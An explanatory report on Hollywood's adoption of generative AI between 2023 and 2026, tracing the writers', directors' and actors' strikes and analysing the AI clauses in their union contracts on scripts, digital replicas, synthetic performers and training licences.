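# Why protests did not stop Hollywood's AI adoption by 2026

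## The dispute, the parties and the stages of film production

Between 2023 and 2026, Hollywood's studios and streaming services adopted generative AI, software that produces new text, images, video or sound from patterns learned in training data, while many of their writers, actors and directors opposed it. *Hollywood har gått in i AI-eran* (Stenlund, 2026), published on the Swedish business site Dagens PS on 4 August 2026, reported that the protests were having no effect on the film industry ("Protesterna biter inte på filmbranschen") and that AI had become a common tool in Hollywood.

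Stenlund was summarizing The Economist's *Hollywood is entering its AI era*, published the same day, but the conclusion about protest is Stenlund's own. The Economist reported that AI was quietly playing a growing part in every aspect of film-making. It did not say whether protest had failed, and one of its first examples suggests that protest had some effect. In May 2026 the studio Amazon MGM approved an AI-supported animated series called Punky Duck, and two days later the director abandoned it after receiving death threats.

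Stenlund also made the narrower claim that so far the industry uses AI mainly to support production, not to replace creators. An actor who struck in 2023 to avoid being replaced by a digital copy could take that as partly good news. The evidence for wide use also comes largely from people with a stake in it. The Economist quoted a co-chief of Netflix (which counts about 300 titles made with some AI in 2026), an executive of Amazon's cloud business and the creator of an AI-generated actor. It also quoted Peter Woodbridge, author of a book on AI and entertainment, who says many studios take a "don't ask, don't tell" approach. If Woodbridge is right, the public examples understate how much AI the studios use. Two weeks earlier, an AFP story that ran as eNCA's *A once wary Hollywood slowly warms to AI* (2026) had described a more open mood, with studios forming partnerships with AI start-ups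 while insisting that the creative process would remain untouched.

### Who bargains with whom

The Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP) does nearly all the bargaining for employers. It was formed in 1982, when several associations that had negotiated separately combined, and according to its *Members, History, and Mission* it now represents 300 production entities. *We're Fighting for the Survival of Our Profession* (2023), by the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, lists the largest as Amazon/MGM, Apple, Disney, NBCUniversal, Netflix, Paramount, Sony and Warner Bros. Discovery. The AMPTP says it has 58 industry-wide agreements.

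Three guilds are central to the AI dispute. The Writers Guild of America (WGA) consists of two sister bodies, West and East, which bargain together. SAG-AFTRA represents actors, including background actors, and had about 160,000 members in 2023. The Directors Guild of America (DGA) represents directors. Camera crews, editors, drivers and musicians have separate contracts negotiated by other unions, such as the stage employees' alliance IATSE and the Teamsters.

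A collective agreement sets minimum terms for everyone whom the signing companies hire to do the work it covers, though a well-known screenwriter can negotiate better ones. The agreement binds only its parties. Under the 2020 text of the WGA's basic agreement, the terms apply chiefly to writers who live and make their deals in the United States, and to writing that a company supervises there. A studio must bring any subsidiary that makes television into the agreement before the subsidiary hires a writer. But when the studio finances a television production by an independent producer who has not signed, it can exclude that production from its own obligations by notifying the guild within ten days of the deal.

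These agreements usually run for three years. In 2026 the writers accepted a four-year term after the studios asked for five, as Screen Daily reported. The memorandum the WGA (2026) signed runs from 2 May 2026 to 1 May 2030. Either side may open talks on a successor by giving written notice between ninety and sixty days before the memorandum expires.

A union gives up the strike, its strongest means of pressure, while its contract is in force. In Article 7 of the WGA agreement, the guild promises not to call "any strike, slowdown or stoppage of work" against the company. The Animation Guild's *No Strike, No Lockout* (2017) lists similar clauses in the directors', actors' and IATSE agreements. Under American labour law, an employer may dismiss or discipline workers who strike in breach of such a clause, according to *NLRA and the Right to Strike*, a guide from the federal labour board (NLRB).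 The exceptions are narrow, such as strikes against certain unfair labour practices by the employer or walkouts over abnormally dangerous conditions. A studio's decision to buy an AI tool would not ordinarily fall under either.

The clause also limits what one union can do for another. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2023), when the writers went on strike in 2023, other Hollywood unions warned their members that employers could not force them to work but might replace or dismiss them if they stayed away.

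Once an agreement expires and the union has given the legally required notices, its members may strike over pay and conditions. The employer may not fire them for striking but can replace them in some circumstances. Article 7 suspends each writer's individual contract during such a strike, and the writer returns afterwards on the old terms if the company asks.

These contract dates matter for the claim in Dagens PS. With some exceptions, the writers could not lawfully strike over AI from late September 2023 until May 2026, and the actors had accepted the same restriction in a contract that ran to 30 June 2026. During that period, Netflix first used generative AI in film-making, in a series released in 2025, and in March 2026 it bought the AI production company InterPositive for almost $600 million. The writers and actors had already given up the right to strike over either decision. The writers'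 next chance to strike lawfully comes in May 2030.

### The strikes of 2023

Hollywood's writers and actors went on strike in 2023, but its directors did not. WGA's *Strike Termination Agreement of 2023* (2023) dates the writers' strike from 2 May to 26 September inclusive, a total of 148 days. The actors joined on 14 July, and their union suspended their strike at 12:01 a.m. on 9 November, after 118 days. For about ten weeks both unions were on strike together, for the first time since 1960. SAG-AFTRA reported that nearly 98% of the actors who voted in June had authorized a strike. Support for the resulting contract was lower, with 78% of voters ratifying it on a turnout of 38% (SAG-AFTRA, 2023).

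AI was one grievance among many. The writers also wanted higher minimum pay, larger staffs on television series, and better residuals, the payments they receive when a company reuses their work. The actors also wanted an 11% raise in the first year and a share of streaming revenue. Because the unions were striking over all these issues at once, nobody can say how much of the writers' 148-day strike or the actors' 118-day strike was due to AI, or whether either union would have struck over AI alone.

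The writers feared machine-written scripts. According to the WGA's *What We Won*, the guild demanded on the eve of the strike that AI not write or rewrite scripts, supply source material for them, or train on scripts written under the agreement. The AMPTP rejected this and offered annual meetings to discuss advances in technology. After the strike, the guild had secured conditions on the use of AI, but not the outright ban on AI writing it had asked for.

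The actors feared digital replicas, which are computer-made copies of an identifiable performer's voice or likeness that a producer can use to create or change a performance. What the studios proposed remains in dispute. According to the version SAG-AFTRA published on 17 July 2023, the companies wanted to scan a background actor, pay for half a day's work, and use the likeness for any purpose forever without consent. (The union's chief negotiator had spoken of one day's pay.) Fortune (2023) reported that outraged actors widely shared the union's claim. A day later, in AMPTP's *Statement from the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers* (2023), the employers accused the union of distorting the facts. They said a company would need the performer's written consent to make a replica, and fresh consent and payment for any later use. The rule on later use, they added, also covered background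 actors.

The two accounts of the offer cannot both be accurate, but they share the premise that a studio may use a replica if the performer agrees and is paid. The public dispute was about whether the studios' terms honoured that principle. The writers opened with something close to a ban, whereas the actors asked from the start for consent and compensation. A settlement that allowed replicas on those terms would therefore not have been a defeat by the actors' own standard.

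### From script to delivery

A film or series begins in development. A producer buys or commissions a story, writers draft and redraft the script, and a company decides whether to finance the project. AI can draft or revise pages at this stage. The WGA's summary of its 2023 terms gives ChatGPT as its example of such software.

Planning, or pre-production, follows. The producers break the script into scenes, draw up a budget and a schedule, cast the roles, and choose locations and designs. Stenlund lists planning shoots among the current uses of AI.

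Filming comes next, when actors, crew and equipment are all on the payroll at once and a lost day is expensive. For Young Washington, the director Jon Erwin used AI to superimpose a torrent on a 50-foot trench, so the actors did not have to perform a potentially dangerous stunt on set. A generated shot can also replace filming altogether, at least in a demonstration. Eline van der Velden, who created the AI-generated actor Tilly Norwood, made a ten-second clip of a police arrest for The Economist in four minutes. Van der Velden estimated that shooting it on location would have taken half a day, but conceded that a professional version would need more takes with the software.

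Post-production is the work done after filming: editing, visual effects, sound and dubbing. Editors choose and order the shots, effects artists add to or alter what the camera recorded, and sound crews build the audio. Netflix's first use of generative AI was in post-production, to simulate a collapsing building in the Argentine science-fiction series The Eternaut.

In the last stage, delivery, the company sends the finished work to cinemas, broadcasters or streaming services, promotes it, and later finds new outlets for it. Social Department, a Los Angeles start-up, uses AI to help studios cut old series into scenes for social media and handle the fiddly conversion from horizontal to vertical video for phones.

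In 2023 the unions fought over scripts and performances, whereas The Economist's examples from actual productions are a torrent, a falling building and historical battles. The magazine mentions script development in general terms but names no film or series with a machine-written script, and it found little evidence that AI was about to replace human stars. These examples don't show whether the strikes kept AI away from writing and acting, or whether studios began with effects because the software was good enough for them and audiences are not attached to a particular collapsing building.

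### Protest, and what slowing would mean

Protest against AI in Hollywood has taken four forms: strikes, demands in contract negotiations, public campaigns, and refusals by individuals to work with the technology. A strike stops production, a campaign threatens a company's reputation, and a refusal deprives it of one person's labour. Criticism by famous directors, such as Christopher Nolan's description of AI as a Trojan Horse, belongs with the public campaigns. The death threats against the director of Punky Duck were intimidation, and it would be unfair to credit or blame the unions for them, but they show that strong feeling about AI can disrupt a project without any union action.

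In this report, adoption means any use of generative AI in work on a film or series, at any stage and of any size, even a single effects shot. Protests plainly did not stop adoption in this sense. They could still have slowed it by blocking a use, delaying it, or attaching conditions to it, and each of these effects needs separate evidence.

Showing that protest blocked a use of AI requires evidence that a company wanted the use, could have carried it out and then gave it up, along with a record tying that decision to the protest. Without that record, an abandoned project can be mistaken for a win for protest. In December 2025, Disney agreed to license characters such as Mickey Mouse to OpenAI for its video model Sora, but the deal collapsed in March 2026 because OpenAI shut the model down. Punky Duck is a better candidate, but a director's departure from one series does not show that Amazon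 gave up AI animation.

Delay is harder to establish, because we would need to know when the company would otherwise have started using AI. Nearly two years passed between the start of the writers' strike and the release of The Eternaut. Caution after the strikes might explain some of that gap, and so might the state of the software in 2023. Internal records of a studio postponing its plans, with the reasons it gave at the time, would be much better evidence than later announcements.

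The first evidence of conditions on AI use is a contract clause, but a clause proves only that a company made a promise. Stronger evidence would show producers asking for consent, paying for replicas, dropping uses when performers refused, and losing arbitrations when they broke the rules. Some evidence suggests that conditions have at least shaped attitudes. Alexandra Shannon of Creative Artists Agency, which represents many stars, told The Economist that clients who worried in 2023 about the exploitation of their likenesses were now excited by AI, provided it came with consent, controls and compensation. Actors had demanded two of those three in the strike. Protest may therefore have contributed to the stars' change of heart, although an agency that negotiates such deals has its own reasons to describe them warmly.

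None of this evidence can be compared with a Hollywood in which nobody struck in 2023, and the available substitutes are poor. Chinese makers of micro-dramas, very short serials for phones, increasingly use AI instead of actors, and they did so without a Hollywood-style strike. But their budgets and audiences are different, so comparing them with Hollywood cannot isolate what the American unions achieved. The writers' win may also have sped up some of the adoption that followed. The WGA valued its 2023 settlement at $233 million a year, against $86 million for the studios' offer before the strike, and higher labour costs give an employer more reason to automate.

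## Contract texts: what writers and directors won

The Writers Guild of America and the studios put the writers' AI terms in Article 72 of the basic agreement, as part of the memorandum that settled the strike (Writers Guild of America, 2023). The terms expressly define generative AI to include software that produces written material. According to *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* (2023), an article in a Harvard law journal, writers worried that studios would use AI to write drafts and hire people only to revise them, because revision pays much less. Mike Schur, who created The Good Place and sat on the guild's bargaining committee, thought the companies might tell writers "we don't need you" before the 2026 talks.

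### The AI-drafted script

The writers' deal still lets studios generate screenplays with AI. The guild's summary, reprinted in Loeb & Loeb's *AI Related Terms of Hollywood Writer's Strike Settlement* (2023), begins "AI can't write or rewrite literary material", but "literary material" is the agreement's term for the writing it covers, which only a person can produce. AI text doesn't qualify, even if it closely resembles a screenplay. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *AI Concerns of WGA and SAG-AFTRA*, a studio may also give a writer AI text that nobody has exploited before and instruct the writer to use it, but it may not treat that text as a first draft when it determines the writer's pay and credit.

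If a studio generates a full screenplay for a high-budget film and hires a writer in autumn 2026 to fix it, Article 72 treats the writer as the screenplay's first writer. The studio therefore owes at least the minimum for a first draft. Without Article 72, the studio could call the job a rewrite, which has a lower minimum. The highest rewrite minimum in the 2026 contract is for a "page-one" rewrite, in which the writer replaces all or nearly all of an existing script. The Writers Guild of America gives that minimum as $57,500 for a high-budget film. On its *Artificial Intelligence* page, the guild uses the same example and tells members that the lower rewrite rate does not apply.

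First-writer status probably also brings a second payment. The 2026 contract guarantees a second step (another paid stage of work on the script) to any writer whom a studio hires for a first draft at up to 225% of the minimum.

Under the contract, AI text that nobody has published or exploited is not source material, so the studio can't use it to reduce the writer's credit or deny the writer "separated rights". These rights, which the writer of an original story keeps, include payments for sequels.

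Credit affects a writer's income for years because residuals depend on it. For an hour-long, high-budget streaming drama, the base for calculating residuals from October 2023 was $30,398 for story and teleplay together and $21,058 for the teleplay alone. A writer who adapts an existing story may receive only the teleplay credit. Without Article 72, a few pages of AI-generated outline could have counted as source material and cost the writer about 31% of the residuals. Under the 2026 memorandum that the WGA signed, a writer with a teleplay credit now receives the full story-and-teleplay residual, provided no other writer has a story credit.

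All of this depends on the writer knowing where the script came from, so the company must disclose whether any material it gives a writer is wholly or partly AI-generated.

Under Article 72, a company also can't require a writer to use a program such as ChatGPT. A writer who wants to use one needs the company's consent and must follow its policies. For example, NBCUniversal's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2025) requires people working on a production to get the studio's written approval before they use such tools, and to notify the line producer or a studio lawyer immediately if they plan to use them.

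The two sides agreed to leave open whether training AI on writers' material is allowed. The guild did not license the practice and reserved the right to argue that it breaches the agreement or other law, a point the studios did not concede. The studios also agreed to meet the guild at least twice a year, if the guild asks, to discuss their current and planned uses of AI.

### Training licences in the writers' 2026 contract

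The 2026 contract keeps all the 2023 terms and adds one on training licences. A company must give the guild written notice if it licenses writers' work to train a commercial AI system. The guild may then ask for a meeting to discuss the licence, including "remuneration, if any". The guild cannot veto the licence, and the contract sets no fee for writers. The studios did not want to set a fee when none of them was about to launch a licensing partnership, according to sources cited in TheWrap's *Writers Guild Releases Tentative Agreement With AMPTP*.

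The duty to give notice is also narrow. It applies only when the company receives compensation, the other party is unaffiliated with it, and the system is public-facing, commercially available and meant to create new outputs. If Netflix trained a private model on its own scripts through InterPositive, the AI company it bought, it would not have to notify the guild under this clause. The guild would have to ask about the model at one of the twice-yearly meetings. The clause also sets no deadline, so a company could apparently sign a licence first and notify the guild afterwards.

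The guild describes the clause as a little more favourable to writers than its wording. In its summary of the deal, the guild includes licences for "the produced projects based on those scripts", but the clause covers "literary material". On its AI page, the guild tells members the companies must give notice "including any remuneration for writers", but in the contract remuneration is only a subject for the meeting. The guild warns in the summary that the memorandum controls wherever the two differ.

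The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* judged that the new term would make licensing slightly more onerous for studios. That seems right. The writers have given up the right to strike until May 2030 if a meeting about payment ends without agreement, but they keep their reserved argument that training on their work is unlawful and their right under labour law to seek information they need to enforce Article 72. A studio that notifies the guild of a licence is therefore informing a possible opponent in court or arbitration, which may make some studios more cautious.

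### The directors' terms

The directors reached their deal in June 2023, about five weeks into the writers' strike. Axios' *Hollywood attempts to set AI rules with DGA deal* (2023) described it as the first labour agreement with specific language on AI. The memorandum that the Directors Guild of America (2023) negotiated with the AMPTP sets out the AI terms in a sideletter, an addition to the main contract.

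Under the sideletter, employers must assign guild members' customary duties to a person covered by the agreement, and they acknowledge that generative AI "does not constitute a person". The guild also represents the assistant directors and unit production managers who organize a shoot, so the rule protects them as well as directors. This promise is firmer than the one the writers obtained. Under Article 72, AI is not a writer, but the Writers Guild's own account of the article includes no promise that a person will write every script.

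An employer that wants to use AI in a film's creative elements must consult the director or other affected employee. TheWrap's *2 Words in the New DGA Contract Have Some Members Worried* reported that some members objected to this term before the ratification vote. The two words, "without consultation", came from the guild's summary of what employers could not do.

Their worry about the phrase is understandable, because a producer who must consult a director doesn't have to follow the director's advice. In a guide to directors' rights on feature films, the Directors Guild of America explains that a producer must consult the director before making a creative decision and consider the advice in good faith. Some changes to stunts require more than consultation. A producer may not make a stunt harder than it was in the shooting script without the director's consent. The guild and the studios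 could have written a similar consent right for AI, but they agreed only to consultation.

The sideletter also lets an employer require employees to obtain consent before using AI, and reject any use that could damage the film's copyright protection or commercial exploitation. Like the writers' agreement, it provides for twice-yearly meetings. The companies also agreed to discuss "appropriate remuneration, if any" for directors' work that is used in training. The writers' 2026 clause contains nearly the same phrase, so on payment for training the writers obtained roughly what the directors already had in 2023, plus a duty to give notice.

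The sideletter was due to expire on 30 June 2026, but the AMPTP renewed it in a four-year contract that guild members approved in June, according to the Directors Guild of America's *DGA Membership Ratifies New Contract by Overwhelming Margin* (2026). The contract also gives directors control over AI-generated footage. The guild's guidance on television episodes, *Episodic Director Creative Rights* (2026), sums up the change as "footage is footage", meaning that the director directs it whether it comes from a camera or a computer, so a studio can no longer plausibly argue that a generated shot isn't directing work.

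That control has limits. The guild's guidance keeps the old rule that the employer must consult the director before using AI in creative elements, so the employer still decides whether to generate a shot. A feature director has an absolute right to prepare a director's cut, but if someone else has the final say over the finished film, the studio could put back an AI shot that the director left out.

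Studios must now tell directors, while negotiating their employment, whether and how a project will use AI, according to TheWrap's *DGA Unveils New Labor Contract Details*. The Miami Herald's *DGA's board backs tentative contract with major studios* reported that employers will also fund a programme to improve directors' AI skills, and that studios must notify the guild if they license a director's work to train a system that will create new work. Like the writers, the directors won this notice but no fixed share of the licence revenue, which the studios refused to negotiate.

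### Could the clauses reduce the use of AI?

The table groups the clauses by the kind of obligation or right they create. It omits the writers' reserved position on AI training because that position preserves a legal argument and creates no new duty.

| Kind of clause | Writers | Directors |
|---|---|---|
| Bans | A company may not treat AI text as literary material, or unpublished AI text as source material (2023) | A company may not assign guild members' duties to AI (2023, renewed 2026) |
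| Consent rights | A writer may refuse to use AI software; a company may refuse to let a writer use it (2023) | A company may refuse to let an employee use AI (2023); the director controls AI footage, but not the decision to generate it (2026) |
| Payment duties | A company that supplies an AI script must pay the writer as its first writer (2023) | Employers fund training in AI skills (2026) |
| Duties to notify or discuss | A company must disclose AI material to the writer and meet the guild on request (2023); it must notify the guild of certain training licences and discuss them on request (2026) | A company must consult on creative uses and meet the guild (2023); it must disclose planned AI use when hiring a director and notify the guild of training licences (2026) |

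The bans rule out replacing a director outright, but they allow nearly every smaller use. An assistant director might use AI to draw up a shooting schedule in an hour instead of a week. The studio might then need that person for fewer days, but it would still have assigned the duty to a person, as the contract requires.

A writer's right to refuse AI could reduce its use one script at a time, but on Akin Gump's reading, the company can still instruct that writer to work from pages someone else generated with AI. The companies' right to refuse may keep more AI out of films, since it covers every writer and director who wants to try a tool. But a studio that uses this right to protect its copyright is not yielding to protest.

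The writers' payment rule probably has the best chance of reducing the use of AI. A studio must pay the minimum fee for a first draft even if it generates the draft with AI, so it saves nothing on that fee. It may still use AI to save time or to get a rough version to show a financier. The rule protects less of the income of writers who normally earn well above the minimum, because a studio could offer them less than usual to work from an AI draft, as long as the offer stayed above that minimum. The directors have no equivalent rule. Their one payment clause is likely to increase the use of AI, because it will produce more directors who know how to work with it.

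The duties to notify or discuss cannot reduce AI use on their own, since a company can comply and then use AI anyway. They might reduce it indirectly, because a director who learns during hiring talks that a film will rely on generated footage can turn the job down or ask for a personal contract that forbids it. A famous director might well get such a contract, but a newcomer seeking a first television episode probably would not.

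### The guilds' case

The guilds could fairly object to having their contracts judged by how much AI the studios use, since they say they were protecting people's work and pay. In the Directors Guild of America's *DGA National Board Unanimously Approves Tentative New Agreement* (2026), Christopher Nolan, the guild's president, listed three priorities for the talks: securing the health plan, protecting jobs, and keeping members secure as AI affects the industry. Nolan has called AI a Trojan Horse, yet he recommended a contract under which employers pay to teach directors to use it. That makes sense if the goal was to keep directors in charge of the new tools.

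On its AI page, the writers' guild likewise presents the technology as an issue of employment and compensation. In the guild's magazine, Henerson (2026) connects the fear of AI in 2023 with studios' efforts to give more work to fewer writers. For some writers, AI was also a matter of principle. John Rogers, a board member of WGA West, told LAist that AI-generated work "is not creative work", and he saw the rule on literary material as more than protection of pay (*Writers say AI terms in WGA deal set guardrails for the industry*).

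The argument about jobs and pay fits the directors and the writers' 2026 contract better than the writers' opening position in 2023, which would have limited the use of AI itself. A studio could use AI on every film it makes and still honour both guilds' contracts, provided it consulted the directors, made the required disclosures, and hired, credited and paid people as the contracts require. Stenlund's observation that AI has become a common tool is therefore not evidence that these clauses failed.

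Even by the guilds' own standard, the AI clauses leave a large gap. They protect a hired writer's fee and a director's post, but they don't set how many people a production must employ. If AI lets a smaller staff do the same work, studios can cut jobs without breaching the AI terms. The writers' best protection against that is a staffing rule elsewhere in their contract that doesn't mention AI. It requires companies to employ two writers in addition to the showrunner during production of certain television series. From January 2027, the rule will also cover pay-television and high-budget streaming series on which the writers' room overlaps with production by up to three weeks.

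## Contract texts: what actors won

Under the writers' contract, a studio that generates a script with AI and hires a writer to revise it must still pay for a first draft. Actors faced a more complicated problem because AI can copy a particular actor or create a character without using one. In 2023 their union, SAG-AFTRA, negotiated separate rules for each case. A producer generally needs an actor's consent for a digital replica and often has to pay to use it. A synthetic is an AI-generated character that passes for a human performer but copies no identifiable one. Producers must bargain with the union over synthetics because there is no individual to ask for consent.

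### Replicas under the 2023 contract

SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Memorandum of Agreement* (2023) distinguishes two kinds of replicas of principal actors. A producer makes an "employment-based" replica as part of an actor's job on a film or series, with the actor's physical participation, typically a scan. The producer uses it to show the actor doing something they never performed. An "independently created" replica is a recognizable copy of an actor whom the producer has not hired for the role, such as a likeness that a star licenses without visiting the set.

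A producer must give an actor 48 hours' notice of a scan, or notice at the time of hiring if the scan is less than 48 hours away. The actor signs or initials the consent separately from the rest of the contract, and the producer must give a "reasonably specific description" of the replica's intended use. SAG-AFTRA told members in its *FAQs on AI* that this would end surprise demands on set, but admitted that a producer can refuse to hire anyone who declines the scan. A star can probably get that condition removed, but an actor with two lines will usually have to choose between the scan and the job.

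The payment rule resembles the writers' first-draft rule. If a replica plays scenes that the actor would otherwise have performed in person, the producer estimates how many days those scenes would have taken and pays the actor's daily rate for each day, or the union minimum if that is higher. For example, if an actor earns $3,000 for one day on set and the replica plays scenes that would have taken four more days, the producer owes another $12,000, plus the residuals that the same work in person would have earned. The producer may still save money on sets, crew and travel, but not on the actor's pay.

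The exceptions cover many of the better-paid actors. A producer owes nothing extra if the actor's existing fee would have covered the additional days, so it can often use a series regular's replica without paying more. It also owes nothing for moving an actor within a scene the actor performed, for example from the front seat of a car to the back. Actors on large flat fees get no extra pay for replicas either. According to SAG-AFTRA's *TV/Theatrical Contracts 2023 Referendum Booklet* (2023), the threshold for such fees on a cinema film rose from $65,000 to $80,000.

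A producer who wants to use an actor's digital replica in a different film needs new consent. The producer must also pay at least the minimum day rate, unless the actor is on a flat fee. The producer can't get that consent when hiring the actor, except for named projects such as a trilogy, and this exception doesn't apply to background actors. These rules prevent the arrangement that SAG-AFTRA accused the studios of proposing in July 2023, in which a company could use a background actor's likeness forever without further consent. Producers also promised not to use replicas to avoid hiring background actors, up to the number the contract covers for a scene.

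For independently created replicas, the 2023 contract required consent and contributions to the union's benefit plans but left the fee to negotiation. It did not require consent for uses that the First Amendment protects, which can include satire, docudramas and biographical films.

Producers kept the most freedom in post-production. They need consent to digitally alter a recorded performance, or to put a replica in new footage for the same film, unless the result remains "substantially as scripted, performed and/or recorded". A separate list exempts changes for purposes such as cosmetics, wardrobe, timing, pitch and "an adjustment in dialogue or narration". A producer can use AI to smooth an actor's skin or tidy a mumbled line without the actor's consent.

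The rules on replica use also do not cover stunts that would seriously endanger a person or scenes where the actor is unrecognizable, such as a masked fight, because studios had customarily used digital technology for both. The contract covers actors who do performance capture, which means supplying the movements and expressions for a digital character, but its rules on replicas and alterations do not apply to them. These exemptions matter for adoption because studios have been most open about using AI in effects and post-production.

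An actor or the union can take a breach to arbitration, but the contract limits the remedy to money. An arbitrator apparently cannot order a studio to remove a digital replica from a finished film.

### The replica rules after 2026

The current contract runs from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2030. Screen Daily reported that 91.4% of voters approved it. Wiggin's *AI and the Creative Industries* reports that Equity, the British actors' union, responded that it would accept "no less than the global industry standard" on AI. *SAG-AFTRA TV Animation Deal Boosts Wages, AI Protections* (Lang, 2026) reported that SAG-AFTRA then also negotiated wider AI protections in television animation. Members ratified those contracts in October.

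The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) lists most of the AI changes next to the rules they replaced. It only summarizes the contract, so some disputes may depend on wording that it paraphrases.

The 2026 contract makes clear that a replica made without a scan counts as employment-based, with the same rules on consent and pay. Producers can now build such a replica from the footage they shoot for the film anyway. Under the 2023 definitions, it was arguably neither employment-based, because the actor had not physically taken part in making it, nor independently created, because the actor was employed in that role. The union read the old text less narrowly. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024), a bulletin for members, told them only that they "might be asked" to take part.

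The new definition of "scripted" closes a loophole in the exception for alterations. Previously, a studio could have filmed a scene in which a politician refuses a bribe, rewritten it so that the politician accepts, and changed the actor's lips and voice to match. It could then have argued that the scene was still "as scripted" because the new script contained the new lines. "Scripted" now refers only to a script that the actor received on or before the last day of performing the scene. The producer may still make changes that stay close to that script without asking the actor, but how close is open to dispute because the 2023 test required only that the scene remain "substantially" the same.

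For an independently created replica, a producer must now pay at least the minimum rate for a day performer, plus residuals if a human actor would have earned them for the same performance. Until 2026, an unknown actor could have licensed a likeness for a token sum. The new minimum is still low. According to the Association of Talent Agents, it applies to the use of the replica, whereas an actor can earn a day's pay for each day of work that an employment-based replica replaces. An actor with no bargaining power could apparently get just one day's minimum pay for a licensed replica used in a leading role.

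The studios gave up a right they had held since 2023 to adjust an actor's voice, lips and face to a foreign language without consent. SAG-AFTRA explained in 2023 that its agreements already permitted dubbing. Producers will need consent before a replica performs a role in another language, but only on films and series whose main shooting period (principal photography) begins on or after 1 July 2027. Productions that start earlier stay under the old rule, as does everything already in a studio's library. The consent required is the original actor's, so a German voice actor who loses the dubbing job to the replica has no say under this clause.

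Under the 2026 contract, a producer may not use an actor's replica during a strike if the use requires consent, even if the actor has already given it, and the actor could refuse to work. In 2023 the union had told members that a producer could keep using a replica during a strike to the exact extent the actor had agreed to beforehand. A studio with enough signed consents could therefore have finished some scenes while the actors in them were on the picket line.

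That second condition may matter in 2030, when the writers could strike in May, about two months before the actors' contract expires. Actors would have no clear right to stay away from work, and a producer could argue that it may also keep using their replicas. Alterations that never needed consent can continue during any strike.

The 2023 contract set no rules for how producers store replicas, and the union pointed worried members to state privacy laws. Producers must now restrict replica access to people with a legitimate business need and make commercially reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorized use or copying. They may use fingerprints, palmprints and iris scans only for purposes related to the film or for security on set. They may not use a minor's replica in nude or simulated sex scenes.

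In 2023 the union thought that a replica's new owner would still need the actor's consent, but it warned that bankruptcy law might allow exceptions. The original producer now remains liable for a replica it sells unless the union approves the buyer's finances and the buyer agrees in writing to follow the same rules, including arbitration. The union has 21 days to respond and may not unreasonably withhold approval. This protection is probably worth more to an actor than the security clause, because there will be a solvent company to claim against.

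Finally, a producer must now have an "articulable business reason" to ask to scan an actor. Under the 2023 contract, it could ask to scan a whole cast in case the replicas proved useful. The new requirement may discourage this, but it is weak. The producer does not have to volunteer its reason during hiring, and the reason does not have to be a good one, so "we may need reshoots" would probably be enough.

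### What counts as a synthetic

The 2023 contract used the term "synthetic performer", which the 2026 contract shortens to "synthetic". A digital character is a synthetic only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. Someone created it with generative AI.
2. The producer has hired no human performer for the role.
3. It is meant to give the clear impression of a human performer, and it does.
4. It is not recognizable as any identifiable performer.
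5. No human provides its voice.

Tilly Norwood, the AI-generated actor, would meet all five conditions if a studio cast her as a human character and generated her voice. The rules on synthetics do not cover a character that fails any of them, although other parts of the contract may apply.

The 2023 contract's condition on generative AI excludes the kinds of computer graphics and visual effects that studios already used, which the contract treats as "traditional AI". If animators use these techniques to create a lifelike character who resembles no identifiable actor, that character is not a synthetic performer, even if an AI model could have produced the same face. As effects software adds generative tools, producers and the union will have trouble distinguishing traditional from generative AI.

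The voice condition probably creates the widest gap. If a producer generates a detective's face and body with AI but hires an actor to speak the lines, the detective isn't a synthetic. SAG-AFTRA confirmed that reading in 2023 and added that the contract would cover the voice work. The actor gets paid for the voice, but the producer does not have to notify the union about the face or show that it adds anything to the film. An actor can usually record a part in less time than it takes to film one, so there may be a real saving. A silent AI character does count as a synthetic if it meets the other conditions, so, oddly, adding a human voice frees the producer from the rules.

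A generated crowd is harder to classify. Hundreds of AI-made spectators in a stadium may have no lines and resemble no actual person. Those close enough to the camera to pass for real people appear to meet every condition for being synthetic performers. But in 2023 the duty to bargain arose only when a synthetic performer replaced someone the producer would have hired under the contract, which covers a limited number of background actors per scene. The union therefore had a good case for bargaining over spectators in the front rows, but a poor one for those in the upper stands.

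The 2026 wording is broader because it applies to "a human role that would otherwise be performed by a human", whether or not the contract covers that person. It is unclear whether a face in a crowd counts as a "role". The ban on using replicas to avoid hiring background actors does not cover synthetic extras who are not copies of real people. The contract also exempts "tiling", which means filling a space with copies of extras the crew has filmed.

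In 2023, SAG-AFTRA acknowledged that studios customarily generate non-human characters without actors. A metal robot easily fits that description, since nobody would mistake it for a human performer. An android who looks exactly like a person is a harder case, because its appearance is human and its role may not be. In TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, listed a character who is "itself synthetic" among the justifications a producer might offer for using AI. That suggests the union expects to argue about androids case by case and does not regard them as exempt.

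Another rule covers generated faces that borrow from real ones. If a producer enters an actor's name and a facial feature, such as the eyes, into a prompt, and that feature is recognizable in the result, the producer must get the actor's consent and negotiate a fee. Under the 2023 text, the producer then owes the union no further discussion or payment for the character, even if only one actor has licensed a single feature. The rule applies only when the prompt names the actor, so an actor whose features appear in the result without being named in the prompt has no claim under it.

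### "Significant additional value"

Under the 2023 contract, a producer who wanted to use a synthetic performer only had to notify the union and bargain in good faith over "appropriate consideration, if any". The contract set no standard for the synthetic performer to meet, and a producer could apparently have used one even if the bargaining ended without an agreement.

The 2026 contract adds a principle "strongly favoring human performances." Producers also state that they "do not intend" to use a synthetic in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. Hazelton (2026), in *SAG-AFTRA reveals details of new four-year deal with producers*, quoted the same verb from the union's announcement. A statement of intent is normally weaker than a promise, but the union can take a violation to arbitration, so the phrase probably binds producers more than it seems to.

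The contract allows a digital replica to count as human performance for this test, so a synthetic has to offer more than either a live actor or a replica could. If a producer wants a synthetic for a fall from a burning building because the stunt would be too dangerous for a person, the union can reply that a replica of a hired actor could do it just as safely. Crabtree-Ireland told TheWrap that, between synthetics and replicas, there is "very little distinction between the two in terms of capabilities". If so, producers will rarely pass the test on the basis of what a synthetic can do on screen.

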